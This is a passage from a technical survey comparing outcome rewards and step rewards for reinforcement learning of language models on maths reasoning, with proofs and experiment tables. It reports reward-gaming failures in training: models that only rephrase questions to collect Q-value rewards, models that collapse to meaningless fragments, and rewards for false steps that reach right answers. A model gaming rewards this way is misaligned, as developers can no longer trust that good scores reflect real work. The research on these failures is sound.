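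The theorems assume an accurate check of every partial response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how a learner could obtain one.

### Training on problems of growing length

Shorter problems with checkable answers offer a way around the barrier. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) analyse chains of $H$ dependent sub-problems, where an attempt succeeds only if every answer is right. Let $q_j$ be the chance of solving sub-problem $j$ after solving all the earlier ones, so that the success rate is $s_H=q_1q_2\cdots q_H$. They prove that for long chains, REINFORCE's squared signal-to-noise ratio with batch size $n$ is of order $n\,s_H$, as in the calculation above. If every $q_j$ starts below some fixed number less than 1, then $s_H$ shrinks exponentially with $H$, and $n$ must grow exponentially to compensate.

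A curriculum starts with single problems and adds one sub-problem each time the model has mastered the latest one. For a final success rate of $c$, mastery means $q_j\ge1-\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ about $\ln(1/c)/H$. At stage $j$ the earlier steps nearly always succeed, so the label mostly reports on the new step. If they succeed every time, the squared ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_j=\frac{n\,q_j(1-q_j)}{(2q_j-1)^2}.$$

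The ratio is lowest at the end of a stage, when failures are rare. It is then about $n\varepsilon$, so the batch needs to grow only in proportion to $H$. With a hundred steps and a final success rate of 50%, the ratio reaches 1 at 140 attempts. Training on the full chain from the start takes about 38,000 attempts if the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and $10^{30}$ if it gets each step right 50% of the time.

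Dense step rewards give the same result. In the theorem, the model receives a reward of 1 after every step as long as it has made no mistake. It then improves one step after another, as in the curriculum, and again needs a batch proportional to $H$. For the total number of samples to be polynomial, the effect of the parameters on $q_j$ must not fade too quickly as $q_j$ approaches 1. The proof also gives each depth its own parameters, whereas a real network shares them across all steps, and it assumes that later stages do not undo earlier ones.

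This result does not conflict with Ren and Xie's exponential lower bound for all-success outcomes, because the labels differ. A label on a chain of length $j$ evaluates the first $j$ steps of the long chain, so it is a checkpoint in Emadi's sense. The curriculum thus replaces step labels with outcome labels on shorter tasks. It gives no guarantee for tasks where only full-length attempts can be checked.

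For the experiments, Motwani and colleagues chained school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, inserting each answer into the next question. One question asks what a babysitter earned, and the next uses ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model, with a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Each length from one to five had 200 prompts with sixteen attempts each, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The comparison runs used the same amount of computing. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new chains:

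| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Growing length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

If errors on the sub-problems were independent, the untrained model would have solved 69% of the two-problem chains. It solved 35%, so carrying a result from one problem to the next seems to be a separate skill, which training on single problems barely improved.

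The curriculum clearly performed best, but the theory explains only part of the results in the table. With a success rate of 3.6%, about 44% of the groups of sixteen would contain a success if all chains of five were equally hard. That signal is sparse but far from exponentially small. Motwani and colleagues' analysis predicts that mixing all lengths is slower than the curriculum by a factor of about $H$, yet the mixed-length run ended well below the untrained model on chains of two or more. Something else, perhaps unstable training, must have contributed. The comparison has no run with step rewards, so the claim that a curriculum matches them is supported only by the proof.

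On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the curriculum model outperformed the original even when both had 128 attempts per problem. Motwani and colleagues conclude that it acquired new abilities instead of just using old ones more reliably. The result fits the barrier theorem, because the shorter chains supplied labels that attempts at long chains alone would not have supplied.

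The gains on other tests were smaller. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. The benchmark has thirty problems, so the curriculum added between one and two correct answers. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training. With a 7-billion-parameter model and chains of harder problems, mean accuracy over chains of one to four problems rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, compared with 47.8% after ordinary training.

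Long problems are often scarce. In a further run, the team used 175 single problems but only 50 chains of four, instead of 100 of each length. Accuracy on chains of four was almost the same, 16.1% against 16.6%, but training used 24% more tokens.

### How much information a label carries

A simpler argument against outcome labels counts bits. A success-or-failure label can supply at most

$$-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

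bits of information, where $p$ is the success rate. That is one bit at 50%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.0015 at 0.01%. A success at the 1% level is worth 6.6 bits, but each of the ninety-nine failures around it is worth only 0.014.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning from outcomes with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that pre-training provides about three bits of information per token for most of its course. Reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a label, and he expected long agent tasks to require over a million. On such tasks, reinforcement learning would provide about a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing. Ord infers that it can make models very capable in the subjects they are trained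 on but will improve their general abilities less than larger pre-training runs did.

He adds that the figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He also says that labels that give partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that many of the bits in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, have little value.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative reply, builds on the last of these points. It tries to explain why reinforcement learning often improves a model greatly within a few hundred or thousand updates. It suggests that most of the bits in next-token prediction concern incidental wording, whereas every bit of an outcome label concerns the task. Dwarkesh Patel concedes a similar point in *bits per sample*, an essay that otherwise stresses how little a model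 can learn from rare successes. Both essays accept that the base model must first reach a reasonable success rate. The reply also calls it doubtful that reinforcement learning could teach a language from nothing, because this would take far too many bits.

One of the reply's arguments against Ord is weak. According to the reply, counting bits per token would predict a large advantage for supervised training on a model's own successful answers, because every token has a target, but in practice such training does worse than policy gradients. However, the model wrote those tokens, so the only new information is which answers passed. A correct count therefore predicts no advantage, and the worse performance is not evidence against Ord.

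In the h1 experiment, at most 16,000 bits of information (two kilobytes) nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five. Training had five stages of 200 prompts with sixteen attempts each, and each attempt produced one label of at most one bit. *sft v rl* (2025) similarly estimates at most 320,000 bits for 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, far fewer than the three million parameters of even a very small add-on to an 8-billion-parameter model. A model that already uses the right method in some of its attempts needs only enough information to favour that method.

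Counting bits gives a valid lower bound on the number of trajectories needed. Identifying the right sequence in a ten-step chain takes ten bits. Under the all-success rule, a trajectory of coin-flip actions provides about 0.011 bits, so certainty requires at least 900 trajectories, consistent with the exponential theorem. In the additive chain, the label can take eleven values and provides about 2.7 bits, so certainty requires at least four trajectories, and eleven are usually enough in practice.

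The same formula can compare outcome labels with step labels, whereas Ord compares outcome labels with pre-training. Suppose an attempt has 100 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and succeeds only if all are right. The outcome label provides 0.05 bits of information, and the 100 step labels together provide 29 bits, about 550 times as much. But training with step labels would not necessarily be 550 times faster, because some of those bits may concern steps the model would soon get right anyway, and a policy gradient uses only part of the information in either kind of label.

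## Step rewards computed from outcomes

Ordinary policy-gradient training gives every token of an attempt the same credit. A developer who can check final answers but has no step labels can still find out which steps helped. The developer returns to a point partway through an attempt, has a model finish it several times from there, and counts how often it succeeds. If six of eight completions succeed after one step and only one of eight succeeds after another, the first step gets the higher score. This method requires no labeling by hand, but the model has to generate far more text.

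*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a training method for mathematics. After each step of a sampled solution, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the completer, wrote eight endings, and a program compared their answers with the known one. The step then gets either a soft label, which is the share of endings with the right answer, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels to train a process reward model, which could then score new solutions without the completer.

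At eight completions per step, an attempt with 50 steps needs 400 completions. The average completion covers about half the attempt, so the model writes nearly 200 times as much text as the attempt contains. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, so the total at that rate is 3.5 million completions multiplied by the average number of steps per solution. They list the computing cost as a limitation but put it well below the cost of human labels.

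Eight completions also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the estimate for each step has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring steps has a standard error of 25. Reducing the error in the difference to 5 points takes 200 completions per step, or 10,000 for the 50-step attempt. A trained scorer can work with fewer completions per step because some of the errors average out over similar steps in different solutions.

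Hard labels add errors of their own. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct but difficult step, all eight completions fail with probability 66%, and the step gets a bad mark. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, that step gets a good mark with probability 83%. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own marks on 160 steps from the GSM8K collection of school problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched their marks on 86% of steps at four completions per step and on fewer at higher numbers, probably because more completions give the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. Soft labels kept improving with more completions, but scorers trained on them did about as well as those trained on hard labels.

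### Advantages and Q-values

Completions estimate $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the average reward still to come if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and a policy $\mu$ chooses every later action. Subtracting $V^\mu(s)$, the average when $\mu$ also chooses the action in $s$, gives the advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward, but using the Q-function instead can lead to the wrong policy.

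The proof uses the performance difference lemma. An advantage is the immediate reward plus the change in expected future reward:

$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=r(s_h,a_h)+\mathbb E\bigl[V^\mu(s_{h+1})\bigr]-V^\mu(s_h).$$

Along a trajectory the values of intermediate states cancel on average, so a policy $\pi$ that collects advantages as its rewards earns

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is the same for every $\pi$, advantages rank policies as the true rewards do. They differ from the true rewards by a shift between steps, which outcome labels cannot reveal and which does not harm planning.

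Estimated advantages work too, provided that the errors are small enough. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be their root-mean-square error over a distribution $\nu$ of states and actions, and $\varepsilon_{alg}$ the loss from imperfect planning. The learned policy then satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2H\sqrt{C_{sa}(\nu)}\;\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_{alg},$$

where $C_{sa}(\nu)$ is the largest coverage ratio between any policy and $\nu$. (The printed theorem uses the mean squared error here, but its proof supports the bound only for the square root.)

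A two-step problem shows what goes wrong with Q-values. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.6 at the first step and 0 at the second, while action $b$ gives 0 and then 0.4. The only choice is at the first step, where $\mu$ picks each action with equal probability, so its average return is 0.5.

| First action | Return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
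| $b$ | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | −0.1 + 0 = −0.1 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of Q-values chooses $b$, although $a$ earns more. This sum counts the later reward of 0.4 twice, at step 1 when it is expected and at step 2 when it is received. Advantages subtract the reward already expected at each step, so their sums equal the returns minus 0.5.

The double counting is worse when a model can add steps at will. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Rewarding Progress* that training on the Q-values of a strong policy produced models that only rephrased the question and never solved it. If the strong policy would succeed 95% of the time after each rephrasing, each one receives a reward of 0.95. Twenty rephrasings then total 19, while a five-step solution totals about 5. A rephrasing has zero advantage, however, because it does not change the chance of success.

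### Completions from weak and strong policies

A learner that looks only one step ahead can choose the wrong action even when its advantages are exact. In the example that Jia and colleagues use against Q-values, the first action goes either left, where the best available reward is 1, or right, where it is 2/3. The completing policy $\mu$ chooses left, but it acts badly after either choice, earning 0 on the left and ½ on the right.

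| First action | Best return | Advantage, step 1 | Advantage of best action, step 2 | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

The summed Q-values favour going right, which loses 1/3. The summed advantages correctly favour going left, but the advantage at step 1 alone also favours going right, because $\mu$ would not make use of the better position. A weak policy's estimates are therefore misleading whenever a good step helps only an agent with skills that the policy lacks.

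This matters because the usual way of adding advantages to policy-gradient training is short-sighted. For a model with policy $\pi$, Setlur and colleagues weight each action by

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h)+\alpha\,A^\mu(s_h,a_h),$$

which credits a step with its own progress under $\mu$ but not with the progress it makes possible later. In the example, if $\pi$ already plays well at step 2, going left gets a weight of 1 and going right gets $2/3+\alpha/2$. For $\alpha$ above 2/3 the training pushes the model the wrong way. Crediting each action with all later advantages as well would remove the danger, but also the benefit. The credit would then be $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$, which differs from ordinary outcome credit only by a baseline, so the average gradient would be the same.

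For a similar reason, adding the model's own advantages doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. $A^\pi$ is $Q^\pi$ minus a baseline, so adding $\alpha A^\pi$ only multiplies the gradient by $1+\alpha$. Setlur and colleagues therefore use the advantages $A^\mu$ of a separate policy $\mu$, which they call the prover. They prove a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises with the variance of $A^\mu$ among the actions the model tries, and falls if the prover and the model rank those actions in opposite ways.

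A prover that nearly always fails gives every step an advantage near zero, and so does one that nearly always succeeds. A convenient family of provers is best-of-$K$, which finishes the attempt $K$ times with the model itself and keeps the best result. If the model's chance of success after a step is $q$, the prover's is $1-(1-q)^K$. For two possible steps with chances of 10% and 20%, this gives:

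| Completions per try ($K$) | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search over partial solutions with a small Gemma model, $K=4$ worked better than $K=2$ or $K=32$.

The theorem that any policy's advantages are valid does not contradict this, because it assumes accurate estimates. In the ten-step all-success chain, a correct first action doubles the coin-flipper's chance of success from 1/1,024 to 1/512. Eight completions sampled after that action include a success less than 2% of the time. Restarting with a weak policy therefore still requires the exponential number of samples that Ren and Xie proved necessary for such outcomes.

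### Training with rollout-based scores

Wang, Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. In one run, each model received a score from an outcome reward model at the end of each solution, and in another it received a score after each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems.

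| Model | Test | Before | Outcome scores | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step scores did better than outcome scores in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Both scorers learned from the same kind of answer check, but the step scorer had eight extra checks for every step of its training solutions. The outcome scorer never received an equal amount of extra data, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of assigning credit to steps from the benefit of more samples.

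Setlur and colleagues reported a larger effect. They wrote that automatic step rewards had previously gained only 1–2% over outcome rewards, and attributed the small gains to scorers that predicted Q-values under the wrong policy. Their own scorers predicted a prover policy's advantages, which they combined with the outcome reward in training. On MATH, Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters ended more than 7% above the same models trained on outcome rewards, and learned about six times as fast. The speed comparison counts the model's training iterations but not the completions needed to train the scorer.

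A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter model. The models trained with step rewards also found right answers more often over many attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards did worse than its supervised starting point, probably because its answers had become less varied. The version trained with step rewards did not show this decline, and it solved many more of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts.

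### Step scores without completions

Some later methods avoid the completions altogether. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), trains a scorer on outcome labels alone and reads step rewards off it. The scorer is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$, and it scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

$$R_\phi(y)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

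where $\pi_{ref}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a scale. Direct preference optimization uses the same ratio. Training raises $R_\phi$ for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones, and each term of the sum then serves as the reward for one token. During reinforcement learning, PRIME keeps updating the scorer with the outcomes of new attempts.

These token rewards are closely related to advantages. The probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives to all possible continuations of a partial response $y_{\le t}$ sum to 1, so

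$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\bigl[e^{R_\phi(y)/\beta}\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is a kind of value that averages the scores of all the reference model's possible continuations, with extra weight on the best ones. Each token's reward is the change in this value. The calculation replaces the completions, but it relies on $R_\phi$ correctly scoring continuations that nobody has sampled or checked.

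Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, use the model being trained as its own scorer. They cut a response into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each cut they insert the known correct answer and read off the probability $C_k$ that the model gives it. A segment's score is the change $\Delta C_k=C_k-C_{k-1}$, and its credit is

$$R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+1.2\,\Delta C_k .$$

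The first part is GRPO's outcome advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The second part requires one extra pass of the model over each response.

In the terms used above, $\Delta C_k$ is the advantage of a segment under a policy that stops reasoning and answers at once. Such a policy completes long problems poorly. A segment that sets up a useful equation may not make an immediate correct answer any more likely, in which case it receives no reward.

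The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models and 7,500 training problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four mathematics tests.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcomes only | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| GRPO with a separate process reward model | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| S-GRPO, scores from early forced answers | 39.1 | 49.6 |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6 | 52.3 |
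| A public model trained with PRIME | – | 50.1 |

Scoring individual steps did not always help, since two of the methods that did so fell below plain GRPO on the smaller model. The gains of GRPO-VPS also depend heavily on small tests. Most of its 2.6-point gain on the smaller model comes from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, and its gain on MATH with the larger model was only 0.2 points.

The PRIME result is weak evidence about the method, because others had trained that model with their own data and settings. The model scored 78.3% on MATH, compared with 75.6% for GRPO-VPS, but only 15.0% on the thirty problems of AIME 2024, compared with 31.7%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues interpret the AIME result as overfitting by learned reward models, but one uncontrolled comparison cannot establish that.

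They also compared $\Delta C_k$ with human marks on steps and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 0.75 and 0.80. If the scores refer to good steps, calling every step good would score 0.75 when 60% of the steps are good, so the results are hard to judge without knowing the share of good steps.

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds step scores from a separate process reward model to the outcome advantage. On 500 MATH problems, the smaller Qwen model was 64.4% accurate with PRPO and 61.2% with GRPO. The scorer was ready-made, and its training had used step judgments from another language model, so the result doesn't test outcome labels alone.

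Another of their runs averaged the step scores and added the result to the outcome reward, so each attempt still received a single number. This run reached 64.0%, so most of the improvement over GRPO appeared without any credit for individual steps. Computing the scores raised the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds, with eight additional processors running the scorer.

Step scores failed when they replaced the outcome. In an ablation by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH was 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with outcomes only and 50.1% with segment scores only. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, its responses got shorter until only meaningless fragments remained. They suggest that necessary but unimpressive early steps received below-average scores. If three early segments score −0.2 each and a good final one scores +0.5, the total is −0.1, so training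 makes the whole sequence less likely and the model learns to stop early. Counting later rewards in full would have credited the early segments with the success they made possible.

### The same checker with more samples

Step rewards computed from completions rely on the same answer checker as plain outcome training, so both have the same training goal. Both can also reward false steps that lead to a correct answer. In the earlier problem about pencils, a rollout-based scorer would give the false second line a high reward because it cancelled the first error. If such scores improve on plain outcome training, the gain cannot come from a better standard of reasoning, and it shows that a learner can benefit from finer credit without human step labels. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that part of the gap between the two kinds of supervision is due to the algorithms.

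The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because every completion adds another outcome label. In some problems, the model would learn more if the same computing were spent on complete trajectories. On the additive ten-step chain with a coin-flipping policy, nine complete trajectories, or 90 actions, reduce the policy gradient's noise to the size of its signal at all ten steps. Completions must be run separately for each step. After step $h$, the remaining $H-h$ choices make the outcome vary, so measuring the advantage equally well takes $H-h$ completions of $H-h$ actions each, even if the average before the step is known. The total is 285 actions for ten steps and 328,350 for a hundred, compared with 90 and 9,900 for complete trajectories.

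Restarting from partway through an attempt helps when success from the beginning is rare but many attempts get most of the way. Suppose a 50-step task requires every step to be right, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It succeeds about once in 194 attempts, so 92% of groups of sixteen contain no success and give GRPO nothing to learn from. Suppose one of the failed attempts made its first mistake at step 41. Eight completions from the end of step 40 have a 97% chance of including at least one success, while completions from the end of step 41 all fail. Comparing these results locates the mistake using only the checker that scores final outcomes.

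## Controlled comparisons of outcome and step labels

Step rewards computed from completions rely only on the answer checker's judgement. Step labels can also come from an independent source that judges each line directly, such as a person, a stronger model or a formal proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026), which describes a scorer trained on step labels grounded in the proof checker Lean, lists human annotators and sampled completions as the main sources of step labels so far. If independent step labels beat outcome labels in an experiment, the finer detail may have helped, the judge may have had information the answer checker lacked, or the judge may have rewarded something else.

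### Grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and step labels on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 7,118 problems from GSM8K and used the 1,319 test problems to measure the share of wrong final answers and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People judged 200 solutions per model to estimate trace error.

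At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem and gave the answer with the most votes, either counted equally or weighted by a learned scorer. Some models had first been trained to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, while the others were given only five worked examples in the prompt. Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, the model sampled many solutions and was trained to imitate those with the right answer or the highest score. All figures are percentages.

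| Starting point | Reinforcement learning from | Votes weighted by | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | – | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | None | – | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Five examples | Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Five examples | Outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | None | Outcome scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
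| Human solutions | None | Step scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The best-known finding comes from the first two rows. Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers rested on flawed reasoning. However, the model that imitated human solutions learned from complete demonstrations, not from grades on its own steps.

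The last four rows compare step and outcome labels more directly, and the differences are tiny. The step scorer did slightly better when it only weighted votes and slightly worse when it also guided training. Trace error is also very uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 4.4% figure would be 0.6% if both raters had to find a mistake and 8.3% if only one did.

The outcome scorer learned from 96 solutions per training problem, about 680,000 in all, which a program marked at almost no cost. The step scorer started from the outcome scorer's weights and then learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. The comparison is therefore between outcome labels alone and the same outcome labels plus a small number of step labels.

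The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to what an algorithm can extract from outcomes. Neither model used human step labels or imitated the dataset's solutions. Replacing the raw answer check with a scorer trained on answer checks reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the raters' ranges overlap. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome scorer's predictions agreed more closely with human marks on the steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from, which likely explains the reduction. On short arithmetic problems, a network can probably recognize a false line more easily than it can predict when one will happen to lead to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

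The paper also concludes that low trace error requires either step feedback or a scorer that imitates it, and gives 12.4% as the best result of reinforcement learning directly on final answers. That figure applies only to models that started from five examples. Another model in the study first imitated human solutions, then trained on final answers and used the outcome scorer for voting. Its trace error was 3.7%.

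### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for step labels on competition problems from MATH. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and used them to train a scorer based on GPT-4. The scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. They tested it by having it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat both an outcome scorer and majority voting for every number of solutions tested. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step scorer reached 72.9%, the outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

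The outcome scorer learned from about ten times as many solutions as the step scorer, and its solutions were drawn at random. The step scorer learned from solutions labeled by annotators, mostly wrong ones that an earlier step scorer had rated highly, because the mistakes a scorer misses are the most useful to label. In a separate test, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions, so part of the step scorer's advantage may come from the choice of solutions.

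A smaller experiment removed this difference. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a smaller model and trained three kinds of scorer on the same solutions. The first received step labels from the large step scorer, which stood in for human annotators. The second received one label per solution from the same large scorer, and the third received the result of the final-answer check. When the scorers chose among 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did clearly better than the others at every training size, and those trained on the large scorer's outcome labels did better than those trained on the answer check.

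This design separates two effects that other comparisons mix together. The gap between the two kinds of outcome label reflects what each one rewards, because the answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and the large scorer rejects many of them. The gap between the large scorer's outcome labels and its step labels reflects the level of detail. Step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they added only the location of that mistake for an incorrect solution and nothing for a correct one. The human-marked solutions averaged about eleven steps, and locating a mistake among eleven steps gives at most 3.5 bits of information.

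The experiment holds the number of solutions equal, but not the number of labels. Lightman and colleagues argue that outcome and step labels would take similar human effort in fields where answers are hard to check, because an annotator deciding whether a solution is entirely correct must look for its first mistake anyway. On MATH, checking answers is free, so a developer could use far more outcome labels for the same money.

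### Why selection is a different test from training

Lightman and colleagues did not change the model that wrote the solutions, so their results concern how to train a scorer. They state that they did not study reinforcement learning. Three differences between their setup and reinforcement learning limit what the results imply for it.

Selecting among candidate solutions requires a learned scorer, whether it is trained on outcome labels or step labels, because a program with access to the right answer would make the test pointless. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers can use such a program to compute the reward. If a learned outcome scorer makes many mistakes on new problems, that is a reason to avoid the scorer, but it is only weak evidence about training with exact outcome rewards.

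Selection also uses only the product of each solution's step scores. The experiment shows that step labels can produce a better judge of complete solutions, but it does not test whether giving different credit to different steps helps a policy learn.

Finally, selection limits how far the output can move from the scorer's training data. Choosing the best of 500 solutions makes any particular solution at most 500 times as likely as before, so the trajectory coverage ratio is at most 500. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer imposes one. Suppose a model writes a useless kind of solution once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer gives it full marks. Only about 5% of groups of 500 would contain one. A training run with a million attempts would produce about a hundred even if their frequency never changed, and rewarding each one makes the next more likely.

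### Rewarding the written reasoning along with the answer

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, a more recent paper, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward while training the policy. They trained a 107-million-parameter language model from scratch on computer-generated stories about people who sell, lend, break and repair objects. In deductive tasks, the model follows an object through these events and identifies who has it at the end. In abductive tasks, it has to work out an event or initial fact that the story omits. Other tasks involve inferring rules about family relations and drawing analogies between them.

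Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is right, and $P$ be 1 if the entire written reasoning matches the correct reasoning. The reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}\lambda P+(1-\lambda)A & \text{if } A=1,\\ 0 & \text{if } A=0,\end{cases}$$

and the team tried $\lambda=0$, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each run used GRPO with six attempts per problem and about 220,000 problems, and the team repeated the series with two selections of training problems. With $\lambda=0$, which rewards only the answer, performance on abductive tasks fell below that of the model before reinforcement learning in both series. A weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this. On deductive tasks the gain was largest at 0.8.

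The result is weaker evidence for step labels than it first appears. $P$ is a single mark for the whole attempt and gives no credit for partly correct reasoning, so both parts of the reward are outcome labels. The test also counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning matched. The reward at $\lambda=1$ is the same as this criterion, while the reward at $\lambda=0$ ignores the reasoning. A model whose right answers rose from 30% to 50% while its fully correct solutions fell from 25% to 20% would therefore score lower on the test. The experiment shows that a policy trained for answers alone can lose correct reasoning, which is a conflict between two goals rather than a lack of information about one.

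GRPO's formula may explain why such a small weight was enough. Suppose all six attempts have the right answer, but only three have the right reasoning. With $\lambda=0$, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With any larger $\lambda$, the rewards are 1 and $1-\lambda$. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$ whether $\lambda$ is 0.2 or 0.8.

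Zhu and colleagues ran each setting only once and warn against treating gaps of a few points as a reliable ranking. The collapse at $\lambda=0$ appeared in both series, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but the exact best weight is uncertain.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores to provide a learning signal on problems where every attempt fails, because GRPO provides none there. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every time on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and still did so on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

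VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all answers are wrong, a separate process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each step. The credit for step $j$ of attempt $i$ is the sum of its own score and all later ones,

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ and $S_i$ the number of steps. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these sums into advantages.

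Agrawal and colleagues trained several variants on MATH and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows each variant's average score across the six sets for the smaller model, in per cent.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 24.8 |
| Dr.GRPO, answers only, with a bias in GRPO's update corrected | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores as one reward, always | 10.0 |
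| Credit for each step, always | 21.7 |
| Product of step scores as one reward, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| Each step's own score, only if all answers are wrong | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

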